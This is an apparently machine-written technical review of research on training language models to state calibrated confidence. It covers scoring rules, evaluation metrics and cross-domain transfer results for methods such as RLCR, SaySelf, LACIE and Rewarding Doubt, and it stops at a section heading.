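# Does calibration learned from confidence rewards transfer to unseen domains?

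## Confidence rewards and how transfer is measured

A language model can state how likely its answer is to be right as a number between 0 and 1, called its stated confidence. The model is calibrated at 0.7, for example, if about 70% of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct. A reader can then use the number to decide which answers need checking. Most language models start out overconfident. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tested several model families on competition mathematics and found an average gap of more than 0.3 between confidence and accuracy in every family, nearly all of it due to overconfidence.

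Since 2024 several research groups have tried to improve models' calibration with reinforcement learning. A model produces answers, a program scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A confidence reward is a score that depends on both the correctness of the answer and the model's stated confidence. Nearly all of the training so far uses mathematics problems or short factual questions, because a program can check those easily. But people also ask models many other kinds of questions, so the method's practical value depends on whether calibration learned on checkable questions holds for other subjects, other answer formats and longer reasoning.

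### Training a model to state a confidence

Most of the experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes a group of responses to the same question. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which introduced RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses 32 responses per question. Each response has four marked parts in a fixed order: the reasoning, the answer, an uncertainty analysis (a passage on what could be wrong with the answer) and the stated confidence. A program checks the answer against a reference and computes a reward. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It raises the probability of the text in responses where the result is positive and lowers it where the result is negative. The digits of the stated confidence are part of that text, so the same update trains them without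 a separate confidence module.

What a stated confidence can measure depends on where it appears in the response. A confidence written before the reasoning can rest only on the question, so it estimates how often the model solves that question. One written after the answer can also take account of the particular reasoning and answer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that the two need different training targets. The target for a confidence stated before the reasoning is the share of correct responses in the group of responses to that question, and the target for one stated after the answer is the correctness of the single response. In RLCR, the model states its confidence at the end, and it is scored against the single response.

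Standard reasoning training does not use a stated confidence. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Papers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), or more plainly, correctness-only training. A wild guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. A lucky guess also earns as much as a well-founded answer. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, the correctness-only model never wrote a confidence during training. They obtained one afterwards by adding a request for a number between 0 and 100 to its finished response.

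Ma and colleagues offer a more formal account of the overconfidence. Correctness-only training maximises the total probability the model places on correct responses, and a model can reach the maximum by putting all its probability on one of them. When several responses are correct, any spread over them scores just as well, so their proposition that every optimum puts all the probability on one response is too strong. It does follow that the reward does not penalise such concentration. The argument is also about the probability a model assigns to its own text, so it applies only indirectly to confidence written as a number. Their measurements are consistent with the argument. When they trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for correctness only, its average confidence on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of its calibration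 error due to overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the training had made the model better at reasoning.

### The RLCR reward and what it guarantees

RLCR adds one term to the correctness reward. Write q for the stated confidence, and 1[correct] for a quantity that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

so a correct answer earns a point, and every answer loses the squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome. Take four responses to one question, two right and two wrong, with one of each stating 0.9 and the other 0.4. The right answers earn 0.99 and 0.64, the wrong ones −0.81 and −0.16. After GRPO subtracts the average of 0.165, the confident correct response has the strongest push upwards (0.825) and the confident wrong one the strongest push downwards (−0.975).

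Now suppose the true chance of being right is 0.5. A model that states 0.5 earns 0.75 when it is right and −0.25 when it is wrong, which averages 0.25. If it states 0.8 it earns 0.96 or −0.64, an average of 0.16. Overclaiming costs it 0.09, the square of the 0.3 by which it overclaimed. This holds generally: for a true chance p, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the model maximizes this expression by stating p as its confidence. Its average reward is then p², which grows with p, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove both properties. The second requires the point for correctness, since some reward designs encourage deliberately wrong answers with a confidence of zero, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.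 *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging over every level of risk a user might tolerate.

The squared penalty is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule grades a probability forecast against what then happened, and it is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the problem to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs, and proposed the squared error now called the Brier score.

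Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem for forecasts that depend on an input. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, these forecasts get the best expected score exactly when the forecast for each input equals the true probability given that input, except on inputs that the data source has zero probability of producing. For a confidence reward, the input is the question together with whatever the model has written about it. The best possible policy is therefore calibrated on the kind of question used in training. If a model trains only on mathematics, history questions have zero probability of appearing in training, so the theorem does not guarantee calibration on them.

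Two imaginary models make this concrete. They behave identically on mathematics. On history both are right 40% of the time, but one states 0.4 and the other states 0.9. Their training rewards are equal, to the last decimal, and no amount of further training on mathematics will favour the better one. If calibration does transfer, this is because of how neural networks happen to extend what they have learned, and only experiments can establish it. (Even within mathematics the theorem describes an optimum, which a finite run on some thousands of questions need not reach.)

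### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

Three measures recur in these experiments. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

Damani and colleagues use ten bins to compute ECE, and a lower ECE is better. Suppose a model gives 40 answers at a confidence of 0.9 and 60 at 0.5, and 30 answers in each group are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

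The Brier score is the average of (q − 1[correct])², the same quantity that RLCR subtracts in training. Lower is again better, and a model that always states 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not its answers are correct. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so if a model halves every confidence it states, its AUROC is unchanged, while its ECE may change a great deal.

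ECE thus measures the level of confidence, while AUROC measures its discrimination, meaning how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. The Brier score combines the two. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the standard way to decompose such a score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the outcomes were to begin with. That last term is a(1 − a), where a is the share of answers in the dataset that are correct, or the model's base rate on that dataset.

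The simplest way to see level and discrimination come apart is a model that states 0.6 for everything.

| Share of answers correct | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 12% | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 91% | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

On the dataset where it is right 60% of the time, this model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues warn about this case, which forecasters have long known about. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that a weather forecast that only repeats the historical average for the date is calibrated by construction. They also stress that calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the events. The model is the same in every row of the table, but its ECE ranges from 0 to 0.48 because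 the questions differ.

Brier scores can also mislead. The score is better in the 91% row than in the 60% row, although calibration is much worse, because outcomes that are nearly always the same are easy to predict. Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing scores directly only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. This is hard to arrange for language models because, unlike two weather forecasters predicting the same rain, two models answering the same questions get different ones right and so are forecasting different events.

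The correctness-only model that Damani and colleagues trained on factual questions gave confidences between 0.85 and 1 on almost every question. Its ECE was 0.88 on obscure facts, where its accuracy was 12%, and only 0.09 on commonsense questions, where its accuracy was 91%. Its AUROC was 0.50 on both. Damani and colleagues treat the 0.09 as a coincidence, and they are surely right.

AUROC can also overstate how well a model judges its own answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each, in which one estimator based its confidence only on each question's true difficulty and ignored the answer. It reached an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.83. A model may therefore get a good AUROC by recognising hard questions, without being able to spot flaws in what it has just written. This matters for transfer because the features that mark an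 algebra problem as hard probably don't help much in recognising a hard geography question.

A low ECE over a whole dataset can also hide large calibration errors within parts of it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that a multilingual model tested in Portuguese had an ECE of 0.045 overall but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Some of that gap arises because ECE is overestimated in small groups, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

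In principle, a reward like RLCR's can teach discrimination. Where half the answers are correct, a model that always states 0.5 loses 0.25 per answer to the penalty, and a model that can tell its better answers from its worse ones loses less. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that in practice the reward teaches too little discrimination, because it scores each answer alone, against 0 or 1, without comparing it to the model's answers to other questions. They measure coverage at 5% risk, which is the largest share of questions a user can accept, taking the most confident answers first, with at most 5% of the accepted answers wrong. On mathematics, coverage was 0.8% for RLCR and 42.4% for a reward that compares confidences across questions. This measure is harsh, because if a model gives its highest confidence value to many answers and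 more than 5% of those are wrong, coverage will usually be close to zero even if the rest of the ranking is sensible. Still, the result is good evidence that a confidence reward can set the overall level of confidence well and leave the ranking weak.

### What a new base rate does to confidence

A change in the base rate, the share of answers that are correct, is enough to break calibration even if the model can still tell its right answers from its wrong ones as well as before. Suppose two ways of working a problem give the same result, and this agreement is four times as common when the answer is right as when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, agreement multiplies the odds of being right by four. At a base rate of 0.5, the odds rise from 1 to 4, so the model should be 0.8 confident. At a base rate of 0.12, the same evidence raises the odds from about 0.136 to about 0.545, which justifies a confidence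 of only about 0.35. At a base rate of 0.91, it justifies 0.98.

A model trained on questions it answers correctly half the time will have learned to report 0.8 confidence when it sees a particular sign that its answer is correct. Its training did not teach it to report 0.35 when it sees the same sign in a harder domain. To do so, it would have to recognize that the questions are harder and lower all its confidence estimates accordingly.

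The same example shows how the three measures respond to a change in base rate. Suppose the sign appears with 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the model states 0.8 when the sign is present and 0.2 when it is absent. At a base rate of 0.5, the model has an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.80. On a dataset where the model is right 12% of the time and the sign is equally informative, AUROC and Brier score are unchanged, but ECE rises to 0.24. A model that stated 0.12 for every question on this dataset would have a Brier score of 0.11 and an ECE of 0. It would do better on both measures, even though its confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as the first model's does.

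This is the main reason to measure level and discrimination separately when a model moves to new questions. A change in the base rate throws off the level, while discrimination gets worse when the signs that separated right answers from wrong ones no longer do so, for example because two methods now agree just as often on wrong answers as on right ones. Level is easier to repair, because a modest number of graded answers from the new domain is enough to fit a simple correction that moves all the confidences up or down. Rescaling the confidences this way keeps their ranking the same, so it cannot restore lost discrimination.

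### Three kinds of shift, and the test sets

Test questions like those used in training are called in-domain, and all others are called out-of-domain. Out-of-domain questions can differ from the training questions in several ways, which ought to affect calibration differently.

A new subject changes the base rate, often by a lot, and it may change which signs of error are useful. For example, a misremembered date usually isn't visible in the text the way an arithmetic slip is.

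The confidence a model should state depends on the answer format. A model with no idea who won a prize should state a confidence near 0 if it must produce the name, but 0.25 if it can pick from four options. Grading also matters, because the stated confidence is in effect a prediction of whether the grader will accept the answer. Some datasets count an answer as right only if it matches the reference string exactly, while others use a second language model to judge whether the answer means the same thing. A model that learned to state confidence under strict matching may have learned to lower it in case a correct answer is worded differently from the reference, which is unnecessary under a lenient judge.

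Reasoning can get longer while the subject and format stay the same, which puts more text between the question and the stated confidence. The model then has more steps at which to make a mistake, and more opportunity to settle on an answer well before it states a confidence. Damani and colleagues capped responses at 1,536 tokens (word fragments) when training on factual questions and at 4,096 for mathematics. Current reasoning models often write many times that.

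Seven public test sets recur in this research. The sizes and grading methods below come from Damani and colleagues; other papers vary them. The last column gives the base rate of their model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B after RLCR training on HotpotQA questions.

| Test set | What it asks | Questions | Grading | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Factual questions that need facts from two of the supplied paragraphs | 1,000 | Exact match | 62.1% |
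| TriviaQA | Trivia, here without any supporting text | 2,000 | Model as judge | 60.8% |
| SimpleQA | Short questions about obscure facts | 4,326 | Model as judge | 12.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge | 1,220 | Model as judge | 91.3% |
| GPQA | Multiple-choice questions by experts in biology, physics and chemistry | 448 | Model as judge | 41.5% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics word problems | 1,319 | Mathematical equivalence | 86.3% |
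| MATH-500 | Harder problems drawn from the MATH dataset | 500 | Mathematical equivalence | 45.4% |

Few pairs of these datasets isolate one kind of shift. Going from HotpotQA to GSM8K changes the subject, the grading and the typical length of the reasoning, and removes the supplied paragraphs. If calibration gets worse, it is unclear which change was responsible. HotpotQA to TriviaQA is a cleaner comparison because both use short factual answers and have almost equal base rates, but the similar base rates also make it a mild test of the overall level of confidence.

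Papers usually report one average over all the out-of-domain sets, which needs a baseline for comparison. Given the base rates in the table, a model that stated a confidence of 0.6 for every question in the six sets other than HotpotQA would have an average ECE of 0.23, an average Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.5. No other constant would give a lower average ECE.

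## Early tests on short factual questions: SaySelf, LACIE and Rewarding Doubt

The earliest transfer tests used short factual questions and mostly small open models. Unlike RLCR, none of the training methods gave a separate point for a correct answer. They were meant to correct the confidence attached to answers the model would have given anyway. Two of them date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest, because their base models are several generations old and a later retest found much smaller effects.

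### Two methods from 2024

In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimated a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly, since a model tends to give different answers when it is unsure. For each of 90,000 HotpotQA questions, they sampled 100 responses from Mistral-7B and grouped those with similar meanings. They kept one correct response per question and labelled it with a confidence score from 1 to 10, based on the share of the 100 responses in its group. GPT-4 compared the groups and wrote a short first-person passage about which facts the model seemed unsure of. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train Mistral-7B to write the reasoning, the answer, this passage and the confidence score.

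Xu and colleagues dropped every question the model never got right, so the fine-tuning data contained no wrong answers. The labels measured how consistent the model was on questions it could solve. Only the reinforcement learning that followed gave the model any feedback on the confidence it stated when it was wrong. It used PPO (proximal policy optimization, an older relative of GRPO) with the reward

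R = 1 − 2(1[correct] − q)²

SaySelf's reward is RLCR's squared penalty, rescaled, without the point for correctness. If the model states its true chance p of being right, the average reward is 1 − 2p(1 − p), which is as high when the answer is certain to be wrong as when it is certain to be right. Tan and colleagues describe this loophole, but SaySelf's accuracy shows little sign that the model used it. During reinforcement learning, accuracy fell from 37.1% to 35.9% on HotpotQA and rose by about two percentage points on average over five unseen datasets.

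Those five were TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that need several facts), FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia), HaluEval (a test for made-up content) and ParaRel (simple facts in varied wording). The table compares the original model when prompted for its confidence, the model after fine-tuning alone, and the full method.

| Test set | Error, prompted | Error, fine-tuned | Error, full method | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, fine-tuned | AUROC, full method |
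|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (in-domain) | 0.667 | 0.370 | 0.356 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.344 | 0.389 | 0.337 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| StrategyQA | 0.536 | 0.395 | 0.391 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| FEVER | 0.453 | 0.390 | 0.370 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| HaluEval | 0.675 | 0.280 | 0.266 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ParaRel | 0.513 | 0.363 | 0.327 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Xu and colleagues call the error in this table ECE, but their formula has no bins. It averages the distance between each answer's stated confidence and its outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). A model that always states 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has an ECE of 0, but it scores 0.48 on this measure. Stating extreme confidences can also lower the error. On HaluEval, where SaySelf was right 84% of the time, stating full confidence for every answer would have scored 0.16, well below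 SaySelf's 0.27. These figures are therefore weak evidence about calibration and aren't comparable with ECE values from other papers.

The AUROC figures are better evidence. On the unseen sets, the average rose from 0.54 with prompting to 0.59 after fine-tuning and 0.66 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added as much on these sets as it did on HotpotQA, but the gain depended on the scoring rule. Xu and colleagues also tried a simpler reward that adds the stated confidence for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. This reward isn't proper, because the confidence that maximizes its expected value is always 0 or 1. With it, AUROC ended between 0.49 and 0.51 on all six datasets, below the model without reinforcement learning. Removing the passages about uncertainty from the fine-tuning data was just as damaging, and AUROC fell below 0.5 on every dataset, even in-domain.

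SaySelf also produced a larger confidence gap between answerable and unanswerable questions than prompting alone did. On a reading-comprehension dataset that mixes the two, its average confidence was 0.74 on answerable questions and 0.50 on unanswerable ones, compared with 0.76 and 0.67 for prompting alone.

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained a model using judgments from a second model, which acted as a listener. The listener read each response with the answer blanked out and estimated, from tone alone, the probability that it would accept the answer. *LACIE* then ranked responses to the same TriviaQA question. Correct answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected tied for best, followed by correct answers that it rejected, then wrong answers that it accepted. The model was trained on about 14,000 pairs of ranked responses, from 10,000 questions,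 using direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other.

On new TriviaQA questions, training raised the AUROC of the listener's probabilities from 0.54 to 0.74 for Mistral-7B. The trained model declined to answer 25% of questions, up from 1%, although the training data contained no refusals. It tended to decline questions that the original model had answered wrongly. The original model had been correct on only 33% of the declined questions, compared with 62% of the rest. The effect carried over from the simulated listener to people. Five annotators accepted 17 wrong answers from the trained model and 32 from the original, but accepted nearly the same number of right answers (30 and 31).

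LACIE's test on an unseen dataset is harder to interpret. On the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, LACIE training raised the share of Mistral-7B's responses that a judge model rated truthful from 0.27 to 0.55, while training on correctness alone raised it to 0.39. With LACIE, the share rated informative fell from 0.99 to 0.90. TruthfulQA counts "I don't know" as truthful but generally as uninformative, so new refusals can explain roughly 0.09 of the 0.28 gain. The rest may come from better answers, or from hedged sentences that the judge no longer treated as false claims. LACIE reports no ECE or AUROC for TruthfulQA, so we can't tell whether the model hedged on its wrong answers or on all answers alike.

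Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) later reported those measures in *ConfTuner*. They reran both training methods on HotpotQA with three newer base models, asked for numerical confidence scores, and computed binned ECE. The table gives averages over four unseen datasets: GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA and TruthfulQA.

| Base model | ECE, untrained | ECE, SaySelf | ECE, LACIE | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, SaySelf | AUROC, LACIE |
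|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.226 | 0.228 | 0.225 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.315 | 0.292 | 0.287 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.380 | 0.370 | 0.320 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

SaySelf lowered ECE by 0.09 to 0.14 on HotpotQA, but by at most 0.02 on the unseen sets. LACIE did a little better on average but was erratic on TruthfulQA, where ECE rose from 0.38 to 0.44 with Llama and fell from 0.57 to 0.42 with Ministral. Li and colleagues ran both methods as baselines for their own method and may have tuned them less carefully than the original teams did, but the results still give little reason to think that either method's calibration transfers to unseen domains.

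### Training the confidence and nothing else

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, a paper in the 2026 programme of the machine learning conference ICLR, isolated the confidence more strictly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct first answers a TriviaQA question without any supporting text. Training then treats the answer as a fixed input, and the model writes a whole number from 0 to 10 for how sure it is, with no reasoning in between. PPO optimizes that number alone. With q as the number divided by ten, the reward is

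R = log q if the answer is correct, and log(1 − q) if it is wrong

Rewarding Doubt clips q to between 0.001 and 0.999, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and rescales the resulting score to run from −1 to 1. Like the squared penalty, the logarithmic score is strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes far more. Before rescaling, raising the stated confidence from 9 to 10 increases the penalty for a wrong answer from 2.3 to 6.9, but improves the score for a right answer by only 0.1. Stating 10 instead of 9 therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above about 98%, compared with 95% for a squared penalty on the same confidence scale.

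Because the answers are fixed before training begins, the model cannot earn more reward by deliberately answering wrongly, a loophole that Tan and colleagues also find in the plain logarithmic reward. Accuracy on TriviaQA therefore stayed at 63.1%.

The method worked very well in-domain. ECE fell from 0.346 for the untrained model with the same prompt to 0.023, and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859. Self-consistency, which has the model reason to an answer ten times and uses the agreement among the answers as its confidence, reached 0.113 and 0.821 with many times the computation per question. The closest alternative was a trained probe, a small separate network that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is right. Its ECE was slightly better, at 0.019, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.817.

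The rise in AUROC to 0.859 must mean that the model got better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. The fall in ECE alone would not show this, because stating a confidence of 0.63 for every answer would also have brought ECE to about zero. The ECE before training, 0.346, is close to the 0.369 that a model with this accuracy would get by stating the maximum confidence of 10 every time, and a histogram confirms that the untrained model mostly stated 8 or more.

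Results with other base models show that a high AUROC does not guarantee a low ECE, even on the training distribution. Qwen2.5-3B had the highest AUROC of any model in the paper, 0.907, but its ECE was 0.148. Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.865 and an ECE of 0.092.

### From trivia to multiple choice

Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested the TriviaQA-trained Llama model on CommonsenseQA and on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The model had to answer with an option's number, and grading was by exact match. In the table, the ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and accuracy is the trained model's.

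| Test set | Correct | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (in-domain) | 63.1% | 0.346 (0.338–0.354) | 0.023 (0.018–0.030) | 0.586 (0.578–0.594) | 0.859 (0.852–0.866) |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.6% | 0.282 (0.221–0.342) | 0.293 (0.269–0.318) | 0.543 (0.474–0.607) | 0.639 (0.607–0.672) |
| MedQA | 51.6% | 0.448 (0.420–0.475) | 0.115 (0.089–0.141) | 0.508 (0.480–0.534) | 0.665 (0.636–0.695) |

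Training on TriviaQA improved both ECE and AUROC on MedQA. The improvement in ECE could come entirely from a lower overall level of confidence, since a model that stated 0.63, its success rate on TriviaQA, for every medical question would also have had an ECE of 0.115. Lower overall confidence would not explain the improvement in AUROC. The untrained model's confidence was no better than chance at ranking its MedQA answers, but after training, a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one about two-thirds of the time.

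On CommonsenseQA, the level of confidence did not improve at all. The trained model's ECE was 0.293, while a constant confidence of 0.63 would have given 0.085. The error probably also changed direction, from overconfidence to underconfidence. A model that is overconfident in every bin cannot have an ECE above its error rate, which here is 0.284, so an ECE of 0.293 implies that at least some confidences were too low. This is not conclusive, because the interval for the ECE extends below 0.284. Most likely, the model was too cautious on most questions, with an average confidence near 0.42. That would fit the change from open questions to multiple choice, where guesses succeed more often. If so, the underconfidence after training was about as large as the overconfidence before it, and the two ECE values don't show the change because ECE ignores the direction of the error.

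The CommonsenseQA baseline also needs some care because its accuracy interval runs from 62.8% to 74.4%, more than twice the width of the trained model's. These widths correspond to roughly 240 answers for the untrained model and 1,300 for the trained one. Perhaps the untrained model often broke the required format and only its readable answers counted, in which case the two models were scored on different sets of questions. The AUROC intervals just touch. A real gain is still more likely than not, but its size is uncertain.

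The trained probe learned from the same model and trivia questions as the verbal method and was just as well calibrated on them, but it transferred less well. Its AUROC was only 0.551 on MedQA and 0.537 on CommonsenseQA, where its ECE was 0.482. Good in-domain calibration does not guarantee transfer. One possible reason for the gap is that the probe reads activations at the answer, whereas the language model can draw on the whole question when it writes its confidence. An answer that consists of an option number may look nothing like the names and places the probe trained on.

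### Several answers to one question

QAMPARI is a dataset of questions with many correct answers, and the model has to list all it knows and give a confidence for each. Only about a quarter of the listed answers were right. Training directly on this task lowered ECE from 0.532 to 0.082 and raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.695. Elsewhere, the paper reports 0.106 and 0.727 for what appears to be the same model. The intervals overlap slightly, so these may be two runs or two evaluations, but differences of 0.02 or 0.03 are weak evidence given this discrepancy.

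The transfer test used a model trained on single answers. On the listing task it reached an ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.662, worse than direct training but much better than no training. When the same model had to give just one answer per QAMPARI question, the figures were 0.154 and 0.724. This is one of the few comparisons in the literature that changes the format and keeps the source of the questions. Going from one answer to a list cost about 0.06 in AUROC and very little in ECE. (The paper describes single-answer training only on TriviaQA, so QAMPARI was presumably new to this model in both tests.)

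QAMPARI also provides the paper's best evidence that the trained model adjusts its average confidence to the difficulty of the questions. A constant confidence of 0.63 would have given an ECE of about 0.38 on this listing task. Average confidence can never differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so if accuracy stayed near 25%, the trained model's average confidence was at most about 0.43, down from roughly 0.63 on TriviaQA. The model had never trained on questions this hard for it, and it still lowered its confidence much of the way towards its accuracy. But the untrained model's average confidence also fell, from about 0.98 on TriviaQA to at most 0.79 on QAMPARI by the same arithmetic. Some of the sensitivity to hard questions therefore existed before training, and training may only have shifted the whole range downwards.

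### "General confidence awareness"

Bani-Harouni and colleagues conclude that their results suggest "the emergence of general confidence awareness". The claim is partly right for discrimination. AUROC was 0.86 on TriviaQA, the training domain, 0.67 on MedQA and 0.64 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The margin over guessing on the two multiple-choice sets was less than half the in-domain margin, but the untrained model had shown almost no discrimination on either set. It remains unclear what kind of ability transferred, because a model could reach an AUROC of 0.66 just by recognising hard questions.

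The claim that the level of confidence transfers is much weaker. Confidence became far too low or stayed far too high on CommonsenseQA, moved to about the right level on MedQA, and moved part of the way there on QAMPARI. A general habit of stating lower confidence would explain most of the change on two of the three datasets, because it makes a model look better calibrated wherever the untrained model was badly overconfident.

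In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, another group, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), used the Rewarding Doubt method to train Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions. They then tested the models on TriviaQA, MS MARCO (web search questions) and NQ-Open (open-domain factual questions). The models were right only about 25% of the time on HotpotQA, but between 52% and 66% of the time on TriviaQA. If they had kept the confidence level they learned on HotpotQA, their ECE on TriviaQA would have been 0.40 for Llama, 0.28 for Qwen and 0.30 for Mistral. The actual values were 0.075, 0.088 and 0.106, which shows that the models did not just stay cautious but raised their confidence on the easier questions by about the right amount.

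On the other two datasets, accuracy was close to the HotpotQA rate or a little above it, so always reporting that rate as the confidence would have worked well. The trained models had a higher ECE than this constant in all six cases. The worst case was Llama on MS MARCO, with an ECE of 0.330 against 0.025 for the constant. Averaged over the three unseen datasets, ECE was 0.204, 0.109 and 0.145 for the trained models and 0.175, 0.117 and 0.142 for the constant.

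| Base model | ECE on unseen sets | ECE of a constant at the HotpotQA rate | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, unseen sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.204 | 0.175 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Qwen | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Mistral | 0.145 | 0.142 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

The comparison flatters the constant, which has only one bin to get wrong, and Brier scores would be fairer. Still, the models' adjustments of level did as much harm as good on average, while most of their discrimination carried over. An AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77 on unseen questions is also clearly better than the 0.64 to 0.67 that Bani-Harouni and colleagues found on multiple choice. The likely reason is that training and test now shared a format, although the base models and datasets differ as well. (Yu and colleagues' untrained baseline derives its confidence from sampled answers, so their results cannot show how much each model's stated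 confidence improved.)

The retest also shows that holding answers fixed during training does not ensure that a model will answer new questions as well as before. Mistral's accuracy on HotpotQA was 24.6% both before and after training, as intended, but its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 17.6% on MS MARCO and from 41.9% to 19.3% on NQ-Open. Qwen showed no such loss. The trained Mistral model also wrote only about a fifth as much text, so shorter reasoning may be the cause.

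Two or three test sets are enough to show that discrimination transfers at all, since an AUROC well above 0.5 on even one unseen dataset is informative, but they are too few to show how the level of confidence transfers. The confidence intervals in *Rewarding Doubt* describe the uncertainty from sampling questions within a dataset. Results on a different dataset could fall far outside them, as the CommonsenseQA and MedQA results do relative to each other. Both datasets also differ from the training set in subject, format and grading all at once. Their base rates are within about 12 points of the training set's, which is why a constant confidence does so well on them. Testing the level properly requires datasets that the model finds much harder or much easier than its training questions.

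## RLCR trained on HotpotQA and tested on six other datasets

Damani and colleagues presented RLCR at ICLR 2026. Their main experiment is a much harder test of the level of confidence than the earlier experiments, because the trained model's accuracy on the unseen datasets ranges from 12% to 91%. They also publish accuracy, AUROC, Brier score and ECE for every dataset, so readers can check the individual results as well as the averages.

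### Training on questions with missing evidence

A standard HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed to answer it. Damani and colleagues built a modified version with eight paragraphs per question. They kept both key paragraphs in a third of the questions, one in another third, and neither in the rest. When a key paragraph is missing, the model has to answer from memory or guess, so the training data contains many questions that warrant low confidence.

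One example question is about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, which none of the accompanying paragraphs gives. The RLCR model answered "French", noted in its uncertainty analysis that this information was missing, and gave a confidence of 0.4. The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", so exact matching would mark "French" wrong. The correctness-only model answered "American" and expressed no doubt.

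Training started from the pre-trained Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been instruction-tuned, and made one pass through 20,000 of these questions. A small extra reward trained the model to write the four parts of the response in order.

The in-domain test uses ordinary HotpotQA questions with both key paragraphs present, so it is easier than the modified training mix. The RLCR model answered 62.1% of the ordinary questions correctly, but only 44.4% of 500 held-out questions from the modified mix. Its ECE was 0.03 on the ordinary questions and 0.08 on the modified ones. If it had stated 44.4% confidence on every ordinary question, its ECE there would have been 0.18, so its confidence did rise when the evidence was complete. Its AUROC was lower on the ordinary questions (0.69) than on the modified ones (0.80). The model probably learned in part to notice missing evidence, which doesn't help on questions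 where both key paragraphs are present.

### Averages over the unseen datasets

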